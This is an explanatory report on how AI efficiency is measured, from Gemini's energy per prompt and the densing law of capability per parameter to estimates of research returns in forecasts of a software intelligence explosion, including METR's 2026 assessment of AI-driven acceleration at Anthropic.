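*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) contains the best-known measurement from a working service. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules) in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier. They attribute a factor of 23 to model improvements and 1.4 to better use of the machines, which multiply to about 32.

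That accounts for the whole reduction without any contribution from better chips, even though Google lists more efficient hardware among the likely reasons for its lower emissions per prompt. The same chips may have served the median prompt in both years, or the factor of 23 attributed to models may include some hardware progress. If chips became 40% more efficient, the factor due to models would be about 16.

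The starting point was also very high. A 33-fold reduction to 0.24 watt-hours per prompt implies about 7.9 watt-hours in May 2024. The outside estimates that Elsworth and colleagues cite for ChatGPT are about 3 watt-hours per prompt in 2023 and 0.3 in 2025. Those estimates depend on rough assumptions, but they suggest that Google started with an unusually energy-intensive service, so the same pace of reduction is unlikely to continue.

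Google's median energy per prompt can drop suddenly because of how it is defined. Elsworth and colleagues calculate each model's average energy per prompt, rank the models by it, and publish the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. Suppose a large model uses 8 watt-hours per prompt and a small one uses 0.24. If the small model handles 49% of prompts, the median is 8. If it handles 51%, the median is 0.24, a 33-fold fall, while the service's total energy use drops by only 4%. Google chose the median because a few prompts with very long outputs, or on poorly used machines, distort the mean. But those prompts, some of which involve long reasoning, can account for much of the energy.

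Even with a perfect average, a prompt does not represent a fixed level of capability. People may ask harder questions as the app improves, or use it for more trivial ones. Answers may change in length, and a newer model may give better answers, or slightly worse ones if Google routes simple requests to a small model. Google did not hold a benchmark score constant between the two dates, so the 23-fold gain understates progress at a fixed capability if quality rose and overstates it if requests became easier. The figure is a good measure of how much electricity a typical use of Gemini takes, which is what Google wanted to find out.

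### Chips, servers and buildings

Energy figures differ by a factor of two or more depending on which equipment they cover. Google's 0.24 watt-hours breaks down as follows:

| Component | Watt-hours per median prompt |
| --- | --- |
| AI chips in use | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 |
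| Whole facility | 0.24 |

Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient tenth of data centers gives 0.10 watt-hours. This method is closer to how laboratory benchmarks measure energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also measure only the chip's energy, using its own sensors, which can be off by 10–15%.

Epoch AI estimates that a data center using Nvidia's GB200 draws 2.44 times as much power as its chips. Other parts of the server multiply the chips' power by 1.53, networking and management machines by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4. Google's ratio of total energy to chip energy is only 1.7, although it includes idle machines. The main difference is that Epoch AI's numbers describe a data center at peak load, which matters for sizing its grid connection, while Google measured average use over time at sites where cooling and electrical losses add about 9%. Replacing the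 1.4 with Google's 1.09 lowers Epoch AI's multiplier to 1.9. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* attributes around 60% of the electricity used in modern data centers to servers, close to the 63% in Epoch AI's estimate.

Chip-only and whole-facility figures give the same annual rate of improvement if the ratio between them stays constant. But comparing last year's whole-facility figure with this year's chip-only figure could show a 2.4-fold improvement when nothing had changed. Elsworth and colleagues found a sixfold difference between two published measurements of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which put it at about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour. The difference was due to the measurement method.

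Calculations from datasheets are further off. At the H100's peak efficiency, a model of that size needs about 0.1 joules per token, or 0.014 watt-hours for a 500-token answer. The lower of the two measurements is about 20 times that. The answers in those tests may not have been 500 tokens long, but their length is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### Energy at a fixed level of capability

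One way to hold capability constant is to run the same model on different hardware. In *InferenceMAX™*, a SemiAnalysis benchmark, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) do this with models including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and report tokens per second per megawatt and cost per token. They find that software keeps raising the output of existing chips between hardware releases. A count of FLOP per task would not show this progress, because the software mostly runs the same arithmetic at closer to the chip's peak speed.

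Chip makers publish much larger gains. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* reports up to 50 times as much output per megawatt for DeepSeek-R1 on Blackwell as on Hopper, the H100's generation, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. The two generations went on sale about two years apart, and a 40% yearly gain would only about double operations per joule in that time. The rest comes from lower-precision arithmetic, faster memory and links, and probably from comparing the systems at a response speed that suits the newer one. The 50-fold figure is also a best case. Tests like these use the same model on both systems, so they don't measure improvements in models.

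Comparing different models at the same score would include that progress, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues provide a rough example. Reducing Alibaba's Qwen3-14B from 16 to 4 bits cut its energy use 3.2-fold, but lowered its score on a set of graduate-level questions from 54.5% to 49.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B at 16 bits scored 48.5%. If energy is proportional to the number of parameters, the larger model at 4 bits uses about 8% more energy than the smaller one for nearly the same score. At a fixed score, the 3.2-fold saving from low precision therefore almost disappears, at least for this pair and compared with using a smaller model.

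For reasoning models, the calculation also has to include the number of tokens generated. Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about seven times as many tokens as Qwen2.5-72B on the Artificial Analysis index but used about 24 times less arithmetic per token, so its total arithmetic was about 3.4 times lower. On the same chips at the same utilization, its energy use would have been lower by the same factor, even though it cost far more to run.

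## Model size: capability per parameter

To run a model at a useful speed, a device has to hold its parameters in memory. The space they need is easy to calculate:

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes of memory in 16-bit form and 13.5 gigabytes in 4-bit form, plus memory for the text it is processing. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes, so its owner can run the 4-bit version but not the 16-bit one. Halving the training compute or the tokens per task would not change how much memory the parameters need. Researchers therefore track capability per parameter separately, mainly to find out what people can run on their own machines.

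### The densing law

The best-known rate for this denominator comes from a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, express a model's score as the size of a standard model that would do equally well. They proceed in four steps:

1. They train a reference family of models of different sizes with one recipe, and fit its loss as a power law in parameters and training tokens.
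2. They fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a benchmark score.
3. For any other model, they work backwards from its score to a loss, and from the loss to the number of parameters a reference model would need after training on a trillion tokens. This number is the model's effective size.
4. They divide the effective size by the actual size to get the model's capability density.

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

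Llama 1, which Meta released in February 2023, has a density below 0.1, so a reference model less than a tenth of its size would score as well. MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the group's own small models, has a density of about 3, so it performs like a reference model with about 12 billion parameters.

Xiao and colleagues then fitted a line to the highest densities over time. The logarithm of the record density rose by 0.0073 a day, so the record doubled every 95 days. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 open models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

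These doubling times correspond to annual factors of about 14 and 11. They are roughly five and four times Ho and colleagues' 2.8 for pretraining FLOP, and close to Anson Ho's later estimate of 10 for all training compute. That closeness means little, because the density figure includes the effect of overtraining. The reference models always get a trillion tokens, so a model trained on more data looks denser. Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3, about 14 months later, on 15 trillion, a roughly 7.6-fold yearly increase. If the record-setting models increased their data at that pace, a 14-fold yearly gain per parameter would be only about a 1.9-fold gain per training FLOP. Xiao and colleagues credit the rise in density largely to more and better training data.

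### Weak points in the estimate

A better recipe for the reference models would lower every density. If it lowered them all by the same factor, the growth rate wouldn't change. But the growth rate does depend on how steeply scores rise with size in the reference family. For example, a new model might score 10 points more than an older one of the same size. If ten times as many parameters add 20 points in the reference family, the new model is 3.2 times as dense. If they add only 10 points, it is ten times as dense. Xiao and colleagues fitted the curve from loss to score on models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. It closely predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions, but the densities of models with hundreds of billions rely on extrapolating it further.

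Benchmark contamination can distort the trend more than it would distort an average, because the trend line follows only the record holders, and one small model with an inflated score can set a record. Xiao and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using only base models, since the data used for later tuning may resemble the test questions. They concede that many developers now mix such data into pretraining, and they took scores from the developers' own reports where they could. They found that density growth on MMLU sped up after ChatGPT's release, from about 6-fold to 14-fold a year, and credited this to investment and a wave of good small models. More tuning for MMLU over the same period would produce a similar speedup.

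Distillation can raise capability per parameter, but the paper's evidence that it explains much of the trend is mixed. Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models, including small versions of Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, with the larger models they came from. All but one had a lower density than the original, perhaps because their developers trained them too briefly. The exception, Gemma-2-9B, is one of the two models the paper names as reaching a density of 3. So distillation doesn't reliably raise density, but it helped set the record at the end of the trend.

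### Total or active parameters

A dense model has only one parameter count to divide by, but newer designs have several. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026, and *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post apparently written by an AI agent, summarises its specifications. The model uses about 3.8 billion of the 35 billion parameters in its main network for each token. It also has a table of 20.5 billion parameters indexed by short sequences of tokens, from which it reads only 16 rows per token. The table below compares Qwen4-35B-A3B with Alibaba's earlier Qwen3.8-27B, which is assumed to be dense, as its name suggests.

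| Parameters counted | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Change from 27 billion | What the count mainly determines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | 3.8 billion | 7.1× fewer | Arithmetic per token |
| Main network | 35 billion | 1.3× more | Fast memory needed |
| Total | 56 billion | 2.1× more | All storage needed |

The newer model scores 25 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 20 for the older one. It is clearly more capable per active parameter, and would be by more than sevenfold even if the scores were equal. Whether it is more capable per total parameter depends on whether five more points are worth doubling the total parameter count, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

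Active parameters are also an imperfect measure of how much arithmetic a model does. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists Inkling 2 Mini, a small model from Thinking Machines, among the best for its number of active parameters. Inkling 2 Mini is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers repeatedly, so it does more arithmetic per token than the usual estimate of two operations per parameter.

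Total parameters still determine how much memory a machine needs, but not all of that memory has to be on the graphics card. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) describes running a 748-billion-parameter model at about 79 tokens a second with a single 24-gigabyte gaming card. The machine also had a server processor and held 468 gibibytes of data in ordinary memory, so few people own a comparable one.

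### Skills and stored facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) is the most detailed reply to the densing law. Li argues that developers can pack skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but not facts. A model can't use reasoning to work out the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to store the year to know it.

To test this, Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, on subjects such as founding years and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then added release date to the regression, using 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026. If factual knowledge per parameter doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size would rise by 1.29 points a month. They rose by 0.13 points (95% interval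 −0.04 to 0.33), which means that factual knowledge per parameter grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year (0.9 to 1.8).

Li ran similar regressions on scores that developers had published for standard tests:

| Test | Models | Yearly gain at a fixed size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 10 | 0.4 points |
| Li's factual questions | 100 | 1.6 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 7 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 10 points |
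| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 24 points |

Li calls this a falsification of the densing law, but it mostly narrows the law's scope, since Li accepts that density has grown on reasoning tests. Li's method also somewhat favours the conclusion. Li sorted the questions by difficulty using six models of increasing size, and dropped the roughly 15% that a smaller model answered and a larger one missed. That removes much of the evidence that a small model can know things a larger one doesn't. The result on SimpleQA, a benchmark Li didn't write, also supports Li's conclusion, but it covers only ten models.

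Li also found that total parameters explain 67% of the variation in factual scores among mixture-of-experts models, while active parameters explain 41%. Facts are presumably spread across all the experts, including those that a given token doesn't use. The better denominator therefore depends on the ability being measured as well as the device.

Some of the gains on reasoning tests probably come from longer training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction* finds that the best scores models achieve with a given amount of training compute stayed stable over time on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but rose on hard mathematics and instruction following. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are two of the tests on which Li found large gains at a fixed model size. If the two samples of models are comparable, small models improved on these tests largely because developers spent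 more training compute on each parameter.

In a rougher check on the trend, AIMultiple divided the benchmark scores of 99 models by the resources they use, including active parameters, and found that this ratio rose 4.6-fold in 2025 and about 2-fold in 2026. This is weak evidence that the densing law is slowing down, because doubling a model's score isn't the same as doubling its effective size, and the tests changed partway through.

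### From the frontier to one graphics card

The lag between the best models and those that run on a home computer is a more practical measure of the same progress. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one RTX 5090, a card costing under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared them on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis index and human votes. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% in July 2025.

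A lag doesn't convert easily into a rate of progress per parameter. Epoch AI's data list the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. Ten months later, Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium beat its GPQA score with 14 billion parameters, about 129 times fewer. But Phi 3 Medium stayed well behind GPT-4 in human votes, where the first small model in the data to pass GPT-4 was Gemma 2, a year later, with 27 billion parameters. Even that 67-fold reduction is far faster than the densing law predicts, probably because OpenAI designed GPT-4 to be capable rather than small.

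The most recent evidence suggests a lag of about eight months. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5, with 27 billion parameters, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored about as well as GPT-5 from August 2025, according to HyperAI's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*. HyperAI ran such models on an H100, a data-center chip, but they would fit on an RTX 5090 in 4-bit form, with some loss of accuracy.

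Later scores don't yet give an updated lag for models that run on a single card, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 in August 2026 (Willison, 2026) but 20 on the version in use in December, so Qwen4's 25 can't be compared with last year's frontier scores.

Open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its capabilities index between January and May 2026.
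- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available private model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

Frontier capabilities therefore seem to reach models that fit on one card roughly four months later than they reach open models of any size, although the figures come from different indexes and dates.

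These lags are probably all underestimates, because developers tend to tune small models for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Faulty hosting of the open models may account for part of that difference. If the same correction applied to small models, the lag to a home graphics card would be more than a year.

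Progress on a fixed device also includes gains from lower precision. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the Artificial Analysis index score of the best open model for a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026. The 2026 model ran with many of its parameters rounded to 2 bits, which let the laptop hold a larger model in the same memory. Only part of this gain in capability per gigabyte is therefore a gain in capability per parameter.

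Model size still matters for factual knowledge. At the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, Osman (2026) predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model as capable as GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters, would fit on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months. By August, this had nearly happened on the Artificial Analysis index, where Qwen3.8-27B scored within a point of GLM-5.2. But Li's fitted line implies that a model 28 times smaller would score about 23 points lower on factual questions, so Qwen3.8-27B would be a poor substitute for GLM-5.2 for someone who needs broad knowledge without an internet connection.

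### A limit on stored information

Li cites two estimates of how much factual information a parameter can hold, about 2 bits and about 3.6 bits. A model with 27 billion parameters can therefore store at most 54 to 97 billion bits of facts, or about 7 to 12 gigabytes. A founding year takes about 9 bits if the model can already narrow it down to the last 500 years or so.

The densing law would soon reach this limit. At 11-fold a year, the 27 billion parameters of August 2026 would shrink to 2.5 billion after one year and 22 million after three. A 22-million-parameter model could hold 5 to 10 megabytes of facts, far too little for a test of broad knowledge, so the trend on such tests has to end within a few years. Li's data suggest that facts per parameter have hardly improved since 2023. No comparable estimate exists for reasoning, and a small model that can search the web doesn't need to store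 as much.

Xiao and colleagues expect the densing law to hold for a considerable time, because investment is high and AI systems may eventually do the research themselves. Either could produce better training methods, but neither would let a model recall a fact it had no room to store.

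## What the choice implies for forecasts of AI takeoff

Forecasts of AI takeoff start from the same possibility that Xiao and colleagues raise, that AI systems may eventually do the research themselves. Takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. A fast takeoff might last months and a slow one decades.

Forecasts of a fast takeoff usually depend on a feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable or cheaper to run, so the systems do more AI research, which leads to better algorithms. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish this software loop from loops in which AI systems also design better chips or help to manufacture more of them. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine what happens once AI systems can do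 all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Progress then has to come from algorithms, so the forecast depends heavily on the measured rate of algorithmic progress.

### Returns to research

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, poses the central question as follows: when cumulative research inputs double, how many times does software double? The answer is called r, the returns to research. Forecasters usually estimate it from past growth:

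r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

With annual factors, this is the logarithm of the efficiency factor divided by the logarithm of the input factor.

In simple models, progress speeds up when r is above 1. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research labor. If r is 1.2, each doubling of cumulative research makes software 2.3 times (2^1.2) as efficient. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but 2.3 times as much labor is available, so it takes 13% less time. If r is 0.9, labor grows only 1.9-fold and the next doubling takes 7% longer. If the first doubling of research takes two months in both cases, software becomes 1,000 times more efficient after about 11 months when r is 1.2, and after about 32 months when r is 0.9.

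The numerator of r is a rate of algorithmic progress, so any disagreement about that rate is also a disagreement about r. The table applies the formula to several published rates, using a made-up figure of 2.7-fold a year for growth in research inputs. That figure is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose about 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025, which would buy 2.7 times as much compute if operations per dollar rose 49%.

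| Published rate | Denominator | Annual factor | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han, recipe and data in small runs | Training FLOP | 1.57× | 0.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains since the LSTM | Training FLOP | 2.1× | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | Training FLOP | 2.8× | 1.0 |
| *The Price of Progress*, GPQA Diamond | Inference dollars, without hardware gains | 3.2× | 1.2 |
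| Anson Ho's 2026 estimate | All training compute | 10× | 2.3 |
| Xiao and colleagues, updated trend | Parameters | 11× | 2.4 |
| MIRI, median for catch-up progress | Training FLOP | 16× | 2.8 |

Some of these rates don't belong in the formula. MIRI's rate is for catch-up progress, which can rely on distillation, and the most advanced AI system has no stronger model to learn from. The per-parameter rate is also unsuitable, because much of the gain probably comes from overtraining. Even with a suitable rate, it's unclear whether r is above 1, since Anson Ho's 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year gives an r between 0.7 and 3.9.

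The choice of research input also affects r. Eth and Davidson use the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort and conclude that software has probably improved faster than that effort has grown, which implies an r above 1. If a company's headcount grew 50% a year while its research compute grew 2.7-fold, Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold progress would give an r of 2.5 per unit of headcount and 1.0 per unit of compute.

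### Smarter models and more copies

A company with a fixed stock of chips can use better algorithms in two ways. A gain per training FLOP lets it train a more capable model with the same compute. A gain per inference FLOP lets it run more copies of a model it already has:

copies = inference FLOP per second ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second for each copy)

Suppose a company's inference chips deliver 10^19 FLOP a second, and its best model has 100 billion active parameters. Each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so a copy writing 50 tokens a second uses 10^13 FLOP a second, and the chips can run a million copies. If a new recipe reaches the same capability with a quarter of the training compute, the parameter count halves under Chinchilla scaling. The company can then run two million copies, so a fourfold gain in training efficiency only doubles the AI workforce.

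Either gain can also occur without the other. Distillation, lower precision and shorter reasoning can multiply the number of copies without improving the best model. Reinforcement learning can produce a much better model that writes ten times as many tokens per task, so the same chips complete a tenth as many tasks.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* combines the two gains in one variable. In its model, experiment compute is constant and AI research labor is proportional to the level of software, so a fourfold software improvement always quadruples labor. In the Chinchilla example, labor grows only with the square root of the software level. If that were the only effect, progress would speed up only if r exceeded 2.

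It probably isn't the whole effect, because a more capable model can do work that no number of weaker copies can. When METR tested OpenAI's models on software tasks, GPT-4o's performance levelled off at tasks that take a person about ten minutes, however many tokens it used. GPT-5 could handle tasks of more than two hours, though it was no cheaper than GPT-4o on ten-minute tasks. An increase in capability therefore adds little effective labor on short tasks but a great deal on long ones.

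The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its newer forecasting model on effective compute, and treats the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a 10,000-fold increase in it. Training efficiency thus determines how capable the AI systems in the model become. The cost of running them matters only in the definitions of milestones such as the "Automated Coder", an AI that can take over a company's programming. A system that could do this only at an enormous price wouldn't count.

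The group's earlier research for *AI 2027* relied less on r and more on estimates of how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without help. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a Forethought paper, gives a chance of about 20% that an explosion would be faster than the *AI 2027* median. It also cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion could continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms.

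The Forethought paper predicts a much longer run of software progress. It assumes that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after automation. It estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would.

These "years of progress" also depend on the measured rate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats one order of magnitude as one year, because effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If physical training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithms improve tenfold, effective compute grows 41-fold, and 6 to 16 orders of magnitude equal about 4 to 10 years of progress. If algorithms improve 2.1-fold, the same range equals about 6 to 17 years. A higher rate of algorithmic progress raises r, which makes an explosion more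 likely, but each further tenfold gain represents less time at the pre-explosion pace.

### When training runs stop growing

Training runs have grown quickly, and some methods save more compute in larger runs, as the MIT experiments with LSTMs and transformers showed. An estimate of r from those years may therefore be too high for a period when the stock of chips is fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through the problem with made-up numbers.

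A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. To match the 2026 model, the 2025 recipe would need 10^26 FLOP. Dividing 10^26 by the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used in 2026 gives an efficiency gain of 3.3 times, while dividing it by the 10^25 used in 2025 gives ten. Davidson guesses that people arrive at the rumoured gains of ten times a year by the second calculation.

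During a software explosion, the company couldn't triple its training run. Davidson therefore proposes training the 2026 recipe with only 10^25 FLOP and asking how much compute the 2025 recipe would need to match that smaller model. In the example, the answer is 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5 times. With research inputs growing 2.7-fold a year, the two comparisons give:

r with the larger run = ln 3.3 ÷ ln 2.7 ≈ 1.2

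r at equal scale = ln 2.5 ÷ ln 2.7 ≈ 0.9

The same two recipes thus predict acceleration by one calculation and a gradual slowdown by the other.

Forecasts often use the comparison with a larger training run. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain in effective compute between two models as the increase in compute needed to match the stronger one without algorithmic innovations. METR asked forecasters for the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That growth could include gains that depend on larger training runs, so it wouldn't prove that progress could continue at that pace on fixed hardware.

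Davidson nevertheless expects the effect on r to be small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute grows much less in that time than over a year. Each measurement also uses the latest recipe as its baseline. Once the old and new recipes both use a mixture of experts, any extra benefit from using it in a larger run helps both and mostly cancels out.

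In Davidson's example, the larger run raises the measured gain by a third, which adds 0.3 to r. If the company instead measured every four months, and each new recipe added an equal share of the dependence on scale, the overstatement over the year would be about 10%, which would add 0.1 to r.

This argument applies to the companies' internal measurements, which outsiders can't see. It offers little reassurance about published estimates that compare methods from the start and end of a decade. Davidson is also guessing how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data needed to check. The most useful figures would be the scores that new recipes reach when trained with the previous year's compute.

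Small experiments can also miss methods that work only in large runs, and measuring more often doesn't help with this. James Tillman and Davidson discuss what this means for automated researchers in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). If a million automated researchers equally share chips that deliver 10^20 FLOP a second for experiments, each gets about 10^19 FLOP a day. That is the size of Patel and Han's largest runs and a millionth of a 10^25 FLOP run. The researchers could pool their compute for larger runs, but then they could test far fewer ideas.

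### Epoch AI's objections

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are more skeptical in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI. They argue that the debate rests on weak data and on models that are probably misspecified. They find some evidence of increasing returns (r above 1) but consider it highly uncertain, and existing estimates fall on both sides of 1. They think more calculations with the same data won't settle the question and that targeted experiments are the best way to make progress.

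One thing an experiment could test is how well labor substitutes for compute. Karthik Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026):

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In a software explosion only labor grows, and ten times as much labor speeds up progress only about 3.5-fold. If r measures the return to labor and compute together, as in the 2.7-fold example, it would have to exceed about 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.55) for progress to accelerate on fixed chips. An r of 1.2 would no longer be enough, whichever recipe comparison produced it. The threshold is lower if labor and compute substitute for each other more easily than this formula assumes. An experiment that gave comparable research teams different amounts of compute could help show how easily they do.

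Eth and Davidson accept that fixed compute and long training runs would slow progress, but think there are plausible ways around both. Algorithmic gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This argument is weaker if the most important experiments have to be large in absolute terms.

Phil Trammell raised another limit in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI. Even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Gains per inference FLOP would then lose value faster than gains per training FLOP, because each extra copy of an automated researcher would add less to research than the one before.

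A reader of Ho and Whitfill's article doubted that experiments on r were the right approach and suggested studying the tasks AI systems would have to take over, and whether those systems are overcoming obstacles such as poor generalization and the inability to keep learning on the job. If AI systems can't do the whole job, human labor remains a bottleneck and r doesn't determine the outcome.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

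METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the source of the 1.9-fold speed-up in AECI scores, is also the best outside evidence on whether the feedback loop has started. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team also saw metrics on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used for each. These are almost exactly the figures needed to calculate progress per training FLOP. But Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details of bottlenecks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

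The public information is mostly a rate per year. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the AECI estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers.

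METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If so, capability per training FLOP must have improved faster than before, unless the gain came from longer reasoning at inference. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

The size of the research speed-up behind a doubling depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at the old pace, algorithmic efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. When capability scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, the required speed-up is:

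speed-up in algorithmic progress = 2 + ln(yearly compute growth) ÷ ln(yearly algorithmic factor)

Cotra puts it at roughly 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra also assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so labor has to speed up by the square of that number. With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, three published rates of algorithmic progress give:

| Earlier algorithmic progress | Required speed-up in algorithmic progress | Required speed-up in labor |
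| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1× a year | 3.9× | 15× |
| 2.8× a year | 3.4× | 11× |
| 10× a year | 2.6× | 7× |

Cotra's rounded estimate is a 4- to 9-fold speed-up in labor, rising to perhaps 10-fold because new ideas become harder to find as research advances. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence. The polls also measured something different, since an engineer who finishes the code sooner may still have to wait for the experiment.

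The calculation assumes that experiment compute stays on its old trend, which METR's public findings don't establish. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. If it scales labor and compute equally, then under the formula above 55% of the extra progress comes from AI labor and 45% from compute, so AI's share of the whole acceleration falls from 80% to 44%.

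According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of this argument, Tadepalli concedes that the argument assumes each extra unit of compute costs the same. If compute gets more expensive as a company buys more, the company will expand its compute less, and AI's share of the credit is larger. But for that share to reach 80%, the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

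Data on how Anthropic divided its chips between uses would have helped settle this dispute. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split compute between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. One employee also said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and a calculation of r should count that input too.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the findings as moderate evidence for a software explosion. Davidson now thinks that better models add much more research labor than expected, and that additional research effort produces somewhat more progress. Davidson updates only slightly on whether labor can compensate for limited compute. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Anthropic's training compute was still growing, so METR couldn't test what would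 happen if that growth stopped.

METR also found that AI systems could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. For now, the evidence is about AI speeding up human researchers. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is over whether that evidence extends to a period when AI does the research without them.

### When AI labor becomes cheaper than human labor

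An AI system that can do a researcher's job won't immediately replace researchers if it costs much more than they do. Frontier models are expensive to run when they first reach a new capability, and a research project takes far more tokens than an exam question. In July 2026, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, a metric for working out when AI agents become more expensive than people (The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*).

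Suppose an AI system first does an hour of a researcher's work for $5,000, and a human researcher costs $200 an hour. The cost has to fall 25-fold before the two are equal. The time this takes depends on which published rate applies:

| Rate of price decline | Yearly fall | Time to match the human cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest model for a newly reached score | 75× | 9 months |
| Cheapest model, scores of all ages | 13× | 15 months |
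| Algorithmic part alone | 3.2× | 33 months |
| Whole market, equal quality | 2× | 56 months |

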